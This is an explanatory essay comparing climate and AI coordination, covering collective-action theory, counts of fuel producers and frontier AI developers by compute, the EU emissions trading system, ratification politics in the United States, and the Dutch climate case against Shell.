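# Companies and governments as the actors in climate and AI coordination

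## The two coordination problems and their actors

Governments face harms that cross borders from both climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a coal plant in one country helps warm all the others. An AI system that escapes its developer's control, or that helps a criminal shut down a power grid, could also hurt people far from the company that built it. Governments have negotiated about the climate since the early 1990s, and people who want international rules for AI often treat those negotiations as a model or a warning.

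Climate and AI coordination differ in who would have to change their conduct. Power stations, farms, factories, cars and homes in every country emit greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies, almost all in the United States and China, build the most capable AI. Domestic regulation, meaning binding rules that one country (or a state within it) imposes on companies under its jurisdiction, might therefore do for AI much of what climate negotiators have tried to do by treaty. How much could it do, and how much would still need agreement between governments?

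### Why climate talks run between governments

In a collective-action problem, each party does better by not contributing, though all would do better if all contributed. Emissions create one because they carry an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity.

Suppose ten identical countries each emit one unit of carbon dioxide, which each could avoid at a cost of $3 billion. Every unit does $10 billion of damage, $1 billion in each country. A country that emits therefore bears $1 billion of the damage from its own unit, and the other $9 billion is an externality. Cutting would cost it $3 billion and save it $1 billion, leaving it $2 billion worse off whatever the other nine do. All ten governments can work this out, so none of them cuts, and each country suffers $10 billion of damage that it could have avoided for $3 billion if all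 of them had cut.

Whether climate change is a collective-action problem depends on who counts as the parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classes it as one among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. Among living individuals it looks worse, because old and rich emitters pass most of the harm on to younger people and the future poor. They would gain little even if they all cut their emissions.

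Thomas Hobbes proposed the classic remedy in 1651, a sovereign who punishes those who do not contribute, so that contributing is in everyone's interest. Inside a country, the government can do this by taxing fuel, licensing power plants and fining those who break the rules. No comparable authority stands above governments, so they have to bind themselves by treaty. Only states, and bodies such as the European Union to which states have given the power, can conclude treaties. An oil company can neither sign a treaty nor pass laws. Since every country emits, and a country that stays outside a treaty still benefits from the cooler climate, negotiators try to bring in nearly everyone, which is slow. Jared Perlo, a policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security, points out in *After Paris* (2025) that governments had held annual climate conferences for two decades before they reached the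 Paris Agreement, whose central emission targets are not binding.

### The companies that build frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As the technology advances, a company that stops improving its models drops out of the group. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. The essay attributes the change to rising needs for data, money and computing power.

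This computing power is called compute. Engineers count operations to measure a single training run and chips to measure a stock of hardware. Compute interests regulators because it is physical. Inspectors can visit a data centre and customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but ideas and software are harder to inspect or intercept. Just Security compares regulating compute to licensing laboratories that handle dangerous biological or nuclear material.

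An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the hardware can then run or alter it. News reports often call such models open-source. A government can impose duties on the developer before publication, but afterwards the developer cannot recall the copies, which sit on machines in many countries. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), most American frontier models are closed, while China promotes cheaper open ones, which some American companies have adopted.

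### Do small groups cooperate better?

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard argument that they do in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a shared good brings a group a total gain of V and costs C, a member who gets a fraction F of the gain profits from paying the entire cost alone when F is greater than C/V. In the example above, C/V is 3/10 and F is only 1/10 for each of the ten equal countries, so nobody acts. If the same $10 billion of damage fell on three countries, each would bear $3.3 billion of the harm from its own emissions. Cutting them costs $3 billion, so each would cut out of self-interest. With a hundred countries, each would bear only $0.1 billion. Ali Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states the assumption behind this arithmetic, that the total harm and the private gain from defecting stay fixed as the number of parties grows.

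Inequality also helps, because a country that bore 40 percent of the damage would cut emissions even in a world of a hundred countries. Olson therefore expected small, unequal groups to be the most likely to provide themselves with a shared good, with the largest member bearing more than its share of the burden.

Larger stakes are only part of the explanation, because members of a small group also notice when one of them defaults. Olson's *collective action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, contrasts an industry of two firms with a group of a million people. Each of the two firms visibly affects the other's profits, so both have a reason to bargain until they reach the best joint result. In the group of a million, one person's default has no perceptible effect on anyone else, so no two members have a reason to bargain. Bargaining is also easier among a few people. In the eighteenth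 century, David Hume similarly observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the other's mind and sees that his own failure would end the project, but that a thousand people could hardly even design the scheme.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell later narrowed the argument in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), showing that large groups are at a disadvantage only when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. When the cost is fixed, a large group may do better because it is more likely to contain someone able and willing to pay. If one person in a hundred would pay, a group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of containing such a person, and a group of a hundred has a more than 60 percent chance. In their pollution example, the cost of cleaning up grows with the number of polluters, but the cost of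 campaigning for a law that makes them clean up does not. So having few AI developers should make it cheaper to apply safety rules and inspect for compliance. It does little to help get the rules passed, and may make that harder, since by Olson's reasoning a few large firms can organise their lobbying more easily than the public can.

A bigger difficulty, which Olson himself saw, is that members of a small group may be rivals. He distinguished inclusive goods, which newcomers can share without loss to the others, from exclusive goods, where one member's gain is another's loss. A tax cut for an industry is inclusive, and its firms will welcome any ally in the campaign for it. A higher price achieved by restricting output is exclusive. Each firm would like the others to restrict output while it sells more, and one firm that refuses to join can ruin the arrangement or demand most of the profit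 for joining. The same firms can form an inclusive group for one purpose and an exclusive group for another.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It resembles the output restriction more than the tax cut because, although everyone benefits from avoiding a disaster, a developer that delays a model loses customers, staff and prestige to one that does not. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describe how one company trims its safety testing to release sooner, its competitors match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like while holding much the same relative positions. Two companies are enough for this to happen. Olson allowed that a holdout does less damage if its costs climb steeply as it expands, and a developer short of chips may be in that position. But his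 argument does not imply that competition will be mild whenever there are few competitors.

### Three relations

"AI coordination" covers three relations that work differently.

The question between a government and a company is whether the government can make the company obey. The government has legislation, licences, fines and courts, but its weakness is that the company has much of the expertise and makes many of the decisions that matter.

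Coordination between companies depends on whether rivals can restrain themselves. In September 2026 the heads of several competing AI companies called for restraint, but Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, judged that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Unlike the companies, a government can pass a law that binds all the rivals in its territory at once, so none of them loses ground to the others by complying. Grey and Segerie offer the pharmaceutical industry as a precedent. Drug makers compete fiercely but seldom cut corners on safety, because they all face the same approval process and the same liability for harm.

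No court or police force can compel two governments to make or keep an agreement with each other, so each must want the agreement and have a way to check that the other is keeping it.

### The claim and the main objection

The strongest case for relying on domestic regulation combines these points. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, few companies can assemble it, and two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all of those companies. Two regulators could therefore do most of the regulating, whereas climate policy depends on almost two hundred governments and countless emitters. Each could end the race among its own companies by law, and each would have a selfish reason to do so, because a country where a powerful system fails may well bear a large part of the harm, as in the three-country example above. If governments still needed some agreement with each other, it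 would need only two principal parties, the number for which Olson's argument works best.

The objection is that the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind the other. An American law can restrain every American developer equally but not Chinese ones, and a Chinese law has the same limitation. ABC News reported in September 2026 that President Donald Trump had resisted calls for stronger AI regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for slower development. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to that country. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about fearmongering and confrontation. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an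 article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who argued that winning the race would not free the winner from the shared risks. Their point is sensible, but it gives little indication of which limits Beijing would accept on its own companies.

The same fear also hindered climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions but exempted China as a developing country. Perlo writes that American politicians concluded the treaty would handicap their own economy. The United States never ratified it.

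Political scientists call the military version of this a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. How firmly the dilemma holds depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing alone. A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), illustrates this by ranking outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. If racing alone ranks 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and lone restraint 1, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The post argues that climate change escapes this pattern over time because mounting damage shrinks the reward for polluting, whereas a lead in AI may only grow. But it concedes that a government which expects to lose control of what it builds should rank racing alone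 near the bottom. Joint restraint then becomes each side's best outcome, and each will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. The post assumes these rankings rather than measuring them, but it does establish that the disagreement is about the value of racing alone. Two regulators may well have the power to do most of the coordinating and still decline to use it if they believe that value is high.

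### How earlier comparisons count the actors

Most writers who compare climate and AI have paid little attention to the number of actors, and those who mention it disagree. Perlo contrasts the two most directly, writing that climate policy has no parallel to the concentration of advanced compute, and that India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely to matter for AI the way they do for emissions. He still makes the familiar recommendation that a summit of many nations should start work on a binding agreement.

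Other sources do not discuss this contrast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes to govern AI as a global commons with many stakeholders, a description that might also fit the atmosphere. The blog post on AGI models both problems as two-player games, so it cannot represent a difference in the number of actors. Dasdan scores several coordination failures on an index and ranks the governance of transformative AI above climate change in severity. The ranking is largely his judgement, since he calls the index heuristic and assigned the scores himself.

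The review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) criticizes the habit of asking what "we" should do about AI, because the word hides the differences between states, international institutions and the few private companies that decide what to build and when to release it.

Grey and Segerie, by contrast, write that AI involves "more diverse actors" than climate change does. This need not contradict Perlo, because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, while a very large number of people can misuse one. Each new open-weight release adds to that number.

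## How many emitters, fuel producers and AI developers there are

The number of actors in climate or AI depends on where in the chain of activity they are counted. Almost 450,000 wells produced natural gas in the United States in 2007, but Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) report in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* that the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93 percent of production in 2006. Millions of households and businesses burned the gas. Lawmakers face the same choice when they select a point of regulation, the place in a chain where a legal duty falls, such as the mine, the power plant or the driver. Comparing all the world's motorists with a few AI laboratories means counting climate actors at the end of their chain and AI actors near the beginning of theirs.

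### Emitters, from the exhaust pipe to the coal mine

Far too many consumers emit greenhouse gases for a regulator to deal with them one by one. The economist Metcalf and the law professor Weisbach counted 247 million registered motor vehicles in the United States. Personal vehicles emitted about a sixth of the country's greenhouse gases, and its more than a hundred million homes emitted about another sixth. These figures are from 2006 to 2008 and have changed since, but not by an order of magnitude.

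The European Union's emissions trading system requires large plants, which it calls installations, to hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 8,704 installations for 2024, alongside 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies. More than half of the installations, 4,872, each emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year, so together they produced at most 12 percent of the roughly one billion tonnes that all installations reported. Another 567 each emitted more than 500,000 tonnes. Fifteen countries have let 621 small installations leave the system and cut emissions by other means. Together, these emit 0.3 percent as much as the installations that remain.

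China's trading system covers more emissions than any other but has fewer members than Europe's. Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026) lists 3,378 emitters: 2,087 in power generation, 962 in cement, 232 in steel and 97 in aluminium smelting. Down To Earth's *China expands carbon market to heavy industries, sets global pace* reports that the system regulates over 60 percent of the country's carbon dioxide, so a few thousand emitters account for most of the carbon dioxide from the world's largest emitting country. The European and Chinese totals are not strictly comparable, because the European one counts sites, and one company may own several.

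A government could tax more emissions from fewer points by collecting the tax where fuel enters the economy. Metcalf and Weisbach calculated that fewer than 3,000 collection points would cover 80 percent of American emissions. Adding sources such as landfills, cement works and steel mills would raise coverage to nearly 90 percent at a modest extra cost.

Officials can tax fuel instead of measuring emissions because a given fuel releases the same amount of carbon whoever burns it. The company that pays the tax need not bear the cost, since a refinery passes it on to motorists in the price of petrol. The tax office would deal with 146 refineries instead of 247 million vehicles, along with 1,438 coal mines, about 500 gas operators and 55 places where gas can cross the border.

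Farm soils are an exception. They released nitrous oxide equivalent to almost 4 percent of American emissions, but nobody can measure it field by field because the amount depends on the soil and on how each farmer works it. Farming and deforestation cause a larger share of emissions in developing countries, so an upstream tax would cover a smaller share there.

When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, no government had put its carbon price that far upstream. They suggest that the Europeans may have priced carbon in the middle of the supply chain to leave out transport, which already paid high fuel taxes. A government can therefore partly choose how many emitters it has to deal with.

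### Fuel producers and their owners

Counting fuel producers worldwide gives the shortest list of climate actors. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first released the Carbon Majors database in 2013, and the British think tank InfluenceMap now updates it. Its analysts multiply each company's production of oil, gas and coal, taken mostly from the company's own reports, by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide that a barrel or tonne of that fuel releases when it burns. They then add the producer's own emissions from flaring gas, leaking methane and burning fuel in its operations. For cement, they count only the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off during manufacture, because the fuel burned to make cement is already counted under the companies that produced it.

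According to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024. Five years earlier, 38 companies accounted for half. The number fell partly because of mergers, but the largest producers have also been expanding. Almost two thirds of the 32 increased their emissions from 2023 to 2024.

Such totals depend heavily on what counts as one producer. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024) attributes 80 percent of emissions from 2016 to 2022 to 57 producers. In the newer edition, all 166 active producers together account for 80 percent of emissions in 2024. The difference comes from how producers are grouped, not from a breakup of the fuel industry. The earlier edition assigned 38 percent of the emissions in the database to whole nations, while the newer one assigns them less than 3 percent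 of the world's emissions, largely because it lists Chinese coal companies separately. It still treats China's cement industry as a single producer, the seventh largest in the world.

The ten largest fuel producers are all fully or majority state-owned, and they accounted for 27.6 percent of global emissions in 2024. All state-owned companies together accounted for about 54 percent, and investor-owned companies for about 24 percent. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips together accounted for 5.5 percent, not much more than Saudi Aramco's 4.3 percent.

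State ownership can make a coal company easier to regulate, because the government can give it orders without passing a law, or harder, because the government depends on its revenue. At the United Nations climate conference in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that countries opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters. For much of the fuel industry, domestic regulation would mean a government restraining a company it owns. By contrast, the large American AI developers belong mainly to private investors.

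### AI developers and the compute they use

AI has no standard unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. The research group Epoch AI compares developers by their compute, which it measures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power as a given stock of AI chips. The conversion uses each chip's highest rated speed, so it only roughly matches real performance.

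Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were each using in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models). Epoch AI started from the electrical capacity of a company's data centres where the company had disclosed it. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. For the other developers, it relied more on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own studies of data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates come from Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The intervals in the table have a 90 percent probability of containing the true figure, if the model is right. The last column gives each developer's share of the total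 for the five.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

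The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own a great many chips and do not disclose how many their AI laboratories use. The other chips serve cloud customers or run other products, such as the systems that choose posts for Instagram feeds.

Economists often summarise shares like these as an effective number of equal-sized firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five equal developers would give 5, and one developer with nearly everything would give a number close to 1. The squares here are 0.081, 0.067, 0.038, 0.026 and 0.010, which add up to 0.222, so the effective number is about 4.5. Errors in the estimates would not change this number much. It is still 3.6 with DeepMind at the top of its interval and the other four at the bottom of theirs.

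The calculation covers only those five developers, so it cannot show how few developers there are in the world. The same method gives 4.9 for the five largest fuel producers. The calculation does show that the American developers are fairly similar in size, so by compute none of them is the dominant member that Olson thought would help a small group.

It is also unclear whether the five use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install after their sale. The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation and the five used about half of them. Likely users of the rest include smaller language-model companies, businesses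 that run open-weight models, and developers of systems for biology, robotics or video.

The share of the leading developers will probably grow. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent. The ranking in the table may already be out of date, because the quantities are changing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors equivalent to two million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier. SpaceXAI has also begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

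OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, mostly from hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. The American hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The data do not capture every owner, but they suggest that a government could reach most of the world's AI compute through these five companies. Two of them, Google and Meta, are also frontier developers.

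### Developers in China

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is roughly a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using. The estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI cites an outside, highly uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, and doubts that smuggling could add the millions needed to close the gap.

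The estimate also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Epoch AI gives no figure for it. Chinese developers may therefore use considerably more computing power than Chinese companies own. Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much any individual Chinese developer uses, mainly because its researchers know the American industry better, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

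Several companies share this smaller stock. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Fortune (2026) also mentions Tencent and Meituan. Meituan is best known for food delivery, but it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors.

China's leading AI companies are still small by revenue. Epoch AI found that the top six earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But they have many customers. Fortune reports that Chinese models held six of the top ten places at one point in mid-July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models from different companies.

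These eight companies and the five American ones make thirteen leading developers. The count is uncertain because Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI projects, whose size Epoch AI could not establish. Meituan's arrival also suggests that a rich company from another industry can still join the list.

### Users and the people who run open-weight models

AI has as many actors as climate change if consumers are counted. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. But people use a closed model through its developer or a cloud company that hosts it, and these companies can block requests and close accounts. A regulator can therefore influence how a billion people use a model by dealing with a few firms, much as a tax on refineries affects every driver.

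Open-weight models have no such gate, and nobody knows how many people run them. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that several European firms, including Siemens, have been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models in their own systems, and that Chinese developers made four of the five best-performing open-weight models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. A government that wanted to regulate the people running models up to that level would have no list of them to start from.

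### Why equal counts do not make equal problems

Regulating AI developers would be a different task from regulating fuel producers even if there were equal numbers of each. Nearly 90 percent of the emissions in the Carbon Majors database come from customers burning the companies' products. Saudi Aramco cannot produce petrol that releases no carbon dioxide when it burns. It can sell less or charge more, but the effect on emissions then depends on how drivers, airlines and factory managers respond, and on whether a competitor supplies the oil instead.

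An AI developer decides what its model learns, how thoroughly to test it, which requests to block and whether to release it. A legal duty on the developer can therefore change the product. Such a duty is less effective for an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of it after release, as an oil producer does with a barrel it has sold. The model may even be the harder problem, since it can be used repeatedly, unlike a barrel of oil.

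Regulating only some of the actors is also less useful in AI than in climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so halving emissions from the plants that produce half the world's power-plant carbon dioxide cuts the power-plant total by a quarter. The danger from AI need not be proportional to compute, so rules that bind the developers using 90 percent of the world's compute could miss the one whose model causes a disaster.

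Dasdan counts many more actors in AI, including universities, research institutions, open-source communities, states and the companies that deploy models. He grades AI as "High" for the number and variety of its actors, the same grade as climate change. In the November 2026 version of his paper, he concedes that counting them all together is "a grading choice" and does not establish that they face the same incentives. His count suits a law against using AI in fraud, but a duty to test frontier models before release would apply to only about a dozen companies.

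His grade for the number of AI actors makes little difference to his conclusion that AI is harder to coordinate than climate change. His index converts each of five grades into a power of ten and takes their geometric mean, which gives AI a score of 3,981 and climate change a score of 1,000. If he graded the number of AI actors as "Low", as he does for states in a nuclear standoff, the AI score would fall to 1,585, which is still higher than the climate score. It would stay high because, in his view, falling behind in AI would be irreversible, the losses could be permanent and nobody could enforce an agreement, and having fewer developers would not change any of this.

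The two fields differ more in the number of governments than in the number of companies. The thirteen leading AI developers are based in two countries, while the twenty largest fuel and cement producers are based in eleven, including Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, India, China and the United States. Those twenty producers account for only 42 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

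## How climate and ozone treaties reach companies

A government that joins a climate treaty promises emissions cuts that others will mostly have to make. The promise does not affect emissions at a particular site until legislators turn it into domestic regulation and officials apply that regulation there. The Paris Agreement reaches Shell's Pernis refinery, near Rotterdam, in this way.

### What the Paris Agreement requires of a government

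In December 2015 almost every government in the world agreed in Paris to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government decides for itself what to do about its emissions. It states its plans in a nationally determined contribution and submits a new one every five years.

Bodansky's *Paris Agreement* (2021) explains that only some of these commitments are legally binding. A government must prepare and submit its contribution, account for its progress, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving that contribution, but it has no legal obligation to succeed. It chooses its own measures, such as taxing fuel, capping industrial emissions, subsidising wind farms or banning petrol cars.

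The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries and had a compliance body with an enforcement branch, but few governments would accept another round of limits after the first expired in 2012. The Paris Agreement dropped binding targets, and nearly every country joined it.

The Paris Agreement relies on publicity for enforcement. Governments report on their emissions and progress every two years, experts review the reports, and other governments ask questions. A committee of 12 helps governments that have problems complying but does not punish them. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress before writing new contributions, which are supposed to be stronger. They acknowledged in the decision adopting the agreement that the first round of contributions was too weak to meet its temperature goals.

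### From a European target to a refinery

The European Union and its member states submit a joint contribution under the Paris Agreement, aiming to cut net emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Their main instrument for power stations and heavy industry is the EU Emissions Trading System, which the EU created by a directive in 2003 and launched in 2005. Each member state must write the directive into national law, so Shell answers to a Dutch regulator for its Pernis refinery. Shell is bound by the Dutch rules but not by the Paris Agreement, because it is not a party to it.

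Lawmakers cap the total emissions of all the sites in the EU's emissions trading system, which produce about 40 percent of the EU's emissions. They issue a matching number of allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide, and issue fewer every year. In its judgment on Shell, The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) noted that the annual reduction would rise from 2.2 percent to 4.4 percent from 2028. The percentage is taken from a fixed historical baseline, so at a given rate the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year.

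A site as large as Pernis needs a permit to emit, and its operator must obtain enough allowances to match its emissions. Governments used to give most allowances away, partly to discourage factories from moving abroad, but they increasingly auction them. Companies can trade allowances with each other. On 10 April 2026, an allowance cost €72.85, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026).

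Operators monitor their emissions under a plan that the national regulator has approved. Most calculate emissions from the quantity and carbon content of the fuel they burn, though some measure the gas in the chimney. An accredited independent verifier checks the annual report, which the operator files by the end of March. By the end of September, the operator must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emitted in the previous year. If it falls short, it still owes the missing allowances and must also pay a penalty of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013. The regulator also publishes its name.

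Suppose a refinery emits a million tonnes in a year and receives 700,000 free allowances. At the April price, allowances for the other 300,000 tonnes would cost about €21.9 million. If the company can cut 100,000 tonnes for €50 a tonne, it saves about €2.3 million. If cutting would cost €120 a tonne, it will buy allowances instead, and the money will go to a government or to another plant that found a cheaper way to cut. Regulators can leave that choice to the company because the cap limits total emissions either way. Failing to hand over enough allowances would cost the company more than buying them, because the penalty alone exceeds the price of an allowance and the company would still owe the missing allowances.

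Governments issued too many allowances in the early years of the EU Emissions Trading System, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. They later tightened the cap. Covered emissions have halved since 2005 but fell by only 1.3 percent in 2025, according to European Commission figures reprinted in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The Commission considers the system on track for its 2030 target of 62 percent below the 2005 level, but emissions would have to fall by more than 5 percent a year for five years to reach it.

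The cap caused only part of the fall. *European emissions trading*, from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of the 5.5 percent drop in German industrial emissions in 2025 to a weak economy. Emissions from power stations fell by 0.4 percent even though electricity generation rose by 1.7 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. But governments also subsidise wind and solar power, so that improvement has several causes too. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin tried to isolate the market's effect by comparing covered sectors with a statistical estimate of what they would have emitted without it. They found that the market had saved more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or about 3.8 percent of the EU's total emissions, which is much smaller than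 the headline fall.

The economist Christoph proposes a similar system for compute in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and sell tradable permits, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits. He acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm and that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold. A cap on total compute might help pace AI development, but a regulator worried about one dangerous model would still have to examine that model.

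### A government can promise only what it can pass at home

European governments could build this system because their parliaments and the EU's institutions approved it. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a negotiator plays two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, parties, industries and voters at home whose consent any agreement will need. He called the set of agreements that would win this consent the win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

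One country's legislature might accept a cut in national emissions of up to 20 percent, while another's might ratify a treaty only if the first country cuts by at least 15 percent. A treaty that sets the first country's cut between 15 and 20 percent could then pass in both. If the first legislature lowers its limit to 10 percent, no treaty can pass in both, even if both presidents want one.

A win-set tends to be smaller when people at home expect to lose little without an agreement, because they can then reject most proposals. Its size also depends on the rules for ratification. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can stop it. Putnam noted that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that her legislature will accept nothing more. But it raises the risk of what he called involuntary defection, in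 which a government makes a promise sincerely but cannot get it ratified.

American climate policy has followed this pattern for three decades. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations framework convention on climate change, which contained only a non-binding emissions goal. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing ones. President Bill Clinton's administration signed such a treaty anyway, the Kyoto Protocol, but never sent it to the Senate.

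Barack Obama's negotiators needed an agreement he could join without the Senate's approval, which is one reason the Paris targets are not legally binding. On the last day of the conference, American officials found the word "shall" in a sentence about developed countries' emission targets and insisted that it be changed to "should". Obama joined the agreement in 2016 on his own authority.

Obama's successors could leave the Paris Agreement on their own authority. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. That same month, Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, although the Senate had approved that treaty. Such a withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice.

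The domestic rules were hardly more stable. A bill for a national emissions trading system passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. Obama's Environmental Protection Agency then tried to limit emissions from power stations under the existing Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and ruled in 2022 that Congress had not authorised the agency to push the electricity industry from coal towards cleaner sources. Congress offered large tax credits for clean energy in 2022, but a new Congress cut many of them back in 2025. In February 2026 the agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. Opponents challenged the revocation in court.

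The United States has far fewer refineries than cars, but this did not help because the missing step was Senate approval, which comes before choosing whether to regulate refineries or cars. A treaty covering five AI companies would need as many Senate votes as one covering 247 million vehicles.

### Reaching companies through the courts

Campaigners who distrust legislators have tried to reach companies directly by suing them. In the Netherlands, Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell. Shell's European sites already had to surrender allowances for most of their direct emissions, but about 90 percent of the emissions at issue came from elsewhere, chiefly from customers burning Shell's products. In May 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its whole group's net emissions to 45 percent below 2019 levels by the end of 2030 (Taylor Wessing, *Will the judgment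 of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift*, 2024). It was the first ruling to require a private company to reduce its effect on the climate, according to Clark (*Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions*, 2026).

The claim rested on a rule of Dutch civil law that makes it unlawful for a company to violate the unwritten standard of care that society expects. Judges decide what that standard requires by looking at legislation, human rights, scientific reports and international guidelines for business. The Paris Agreement could therefore influence the case even though it imposes no duties on Shell.

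In November 2024 The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order but kept part of the reasoning. The judges agreed that large fossil fuel producers have a duty to limit their emissions, even where no statute requires it. But they could not derive a percentage from that duty, because a cut of 45 percent is a global average and some companies and sectors will have to do more than others. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning another company's coal, for example, Shell's emissions would rise while the world's fell. The judges also saw no threat that Shell would breach its duty on emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys, because it already had a stricter target for these and had met most of it.

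They also accepted that Shell could have met a limit on its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers. Other traders would then have sold the same fuel. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), arguing that a ruling would not reduce demand for petrol, diesel or gas. The argument is self-interested but strong against regulating a single seller, though weaker against a rule that covers every seller in the market.

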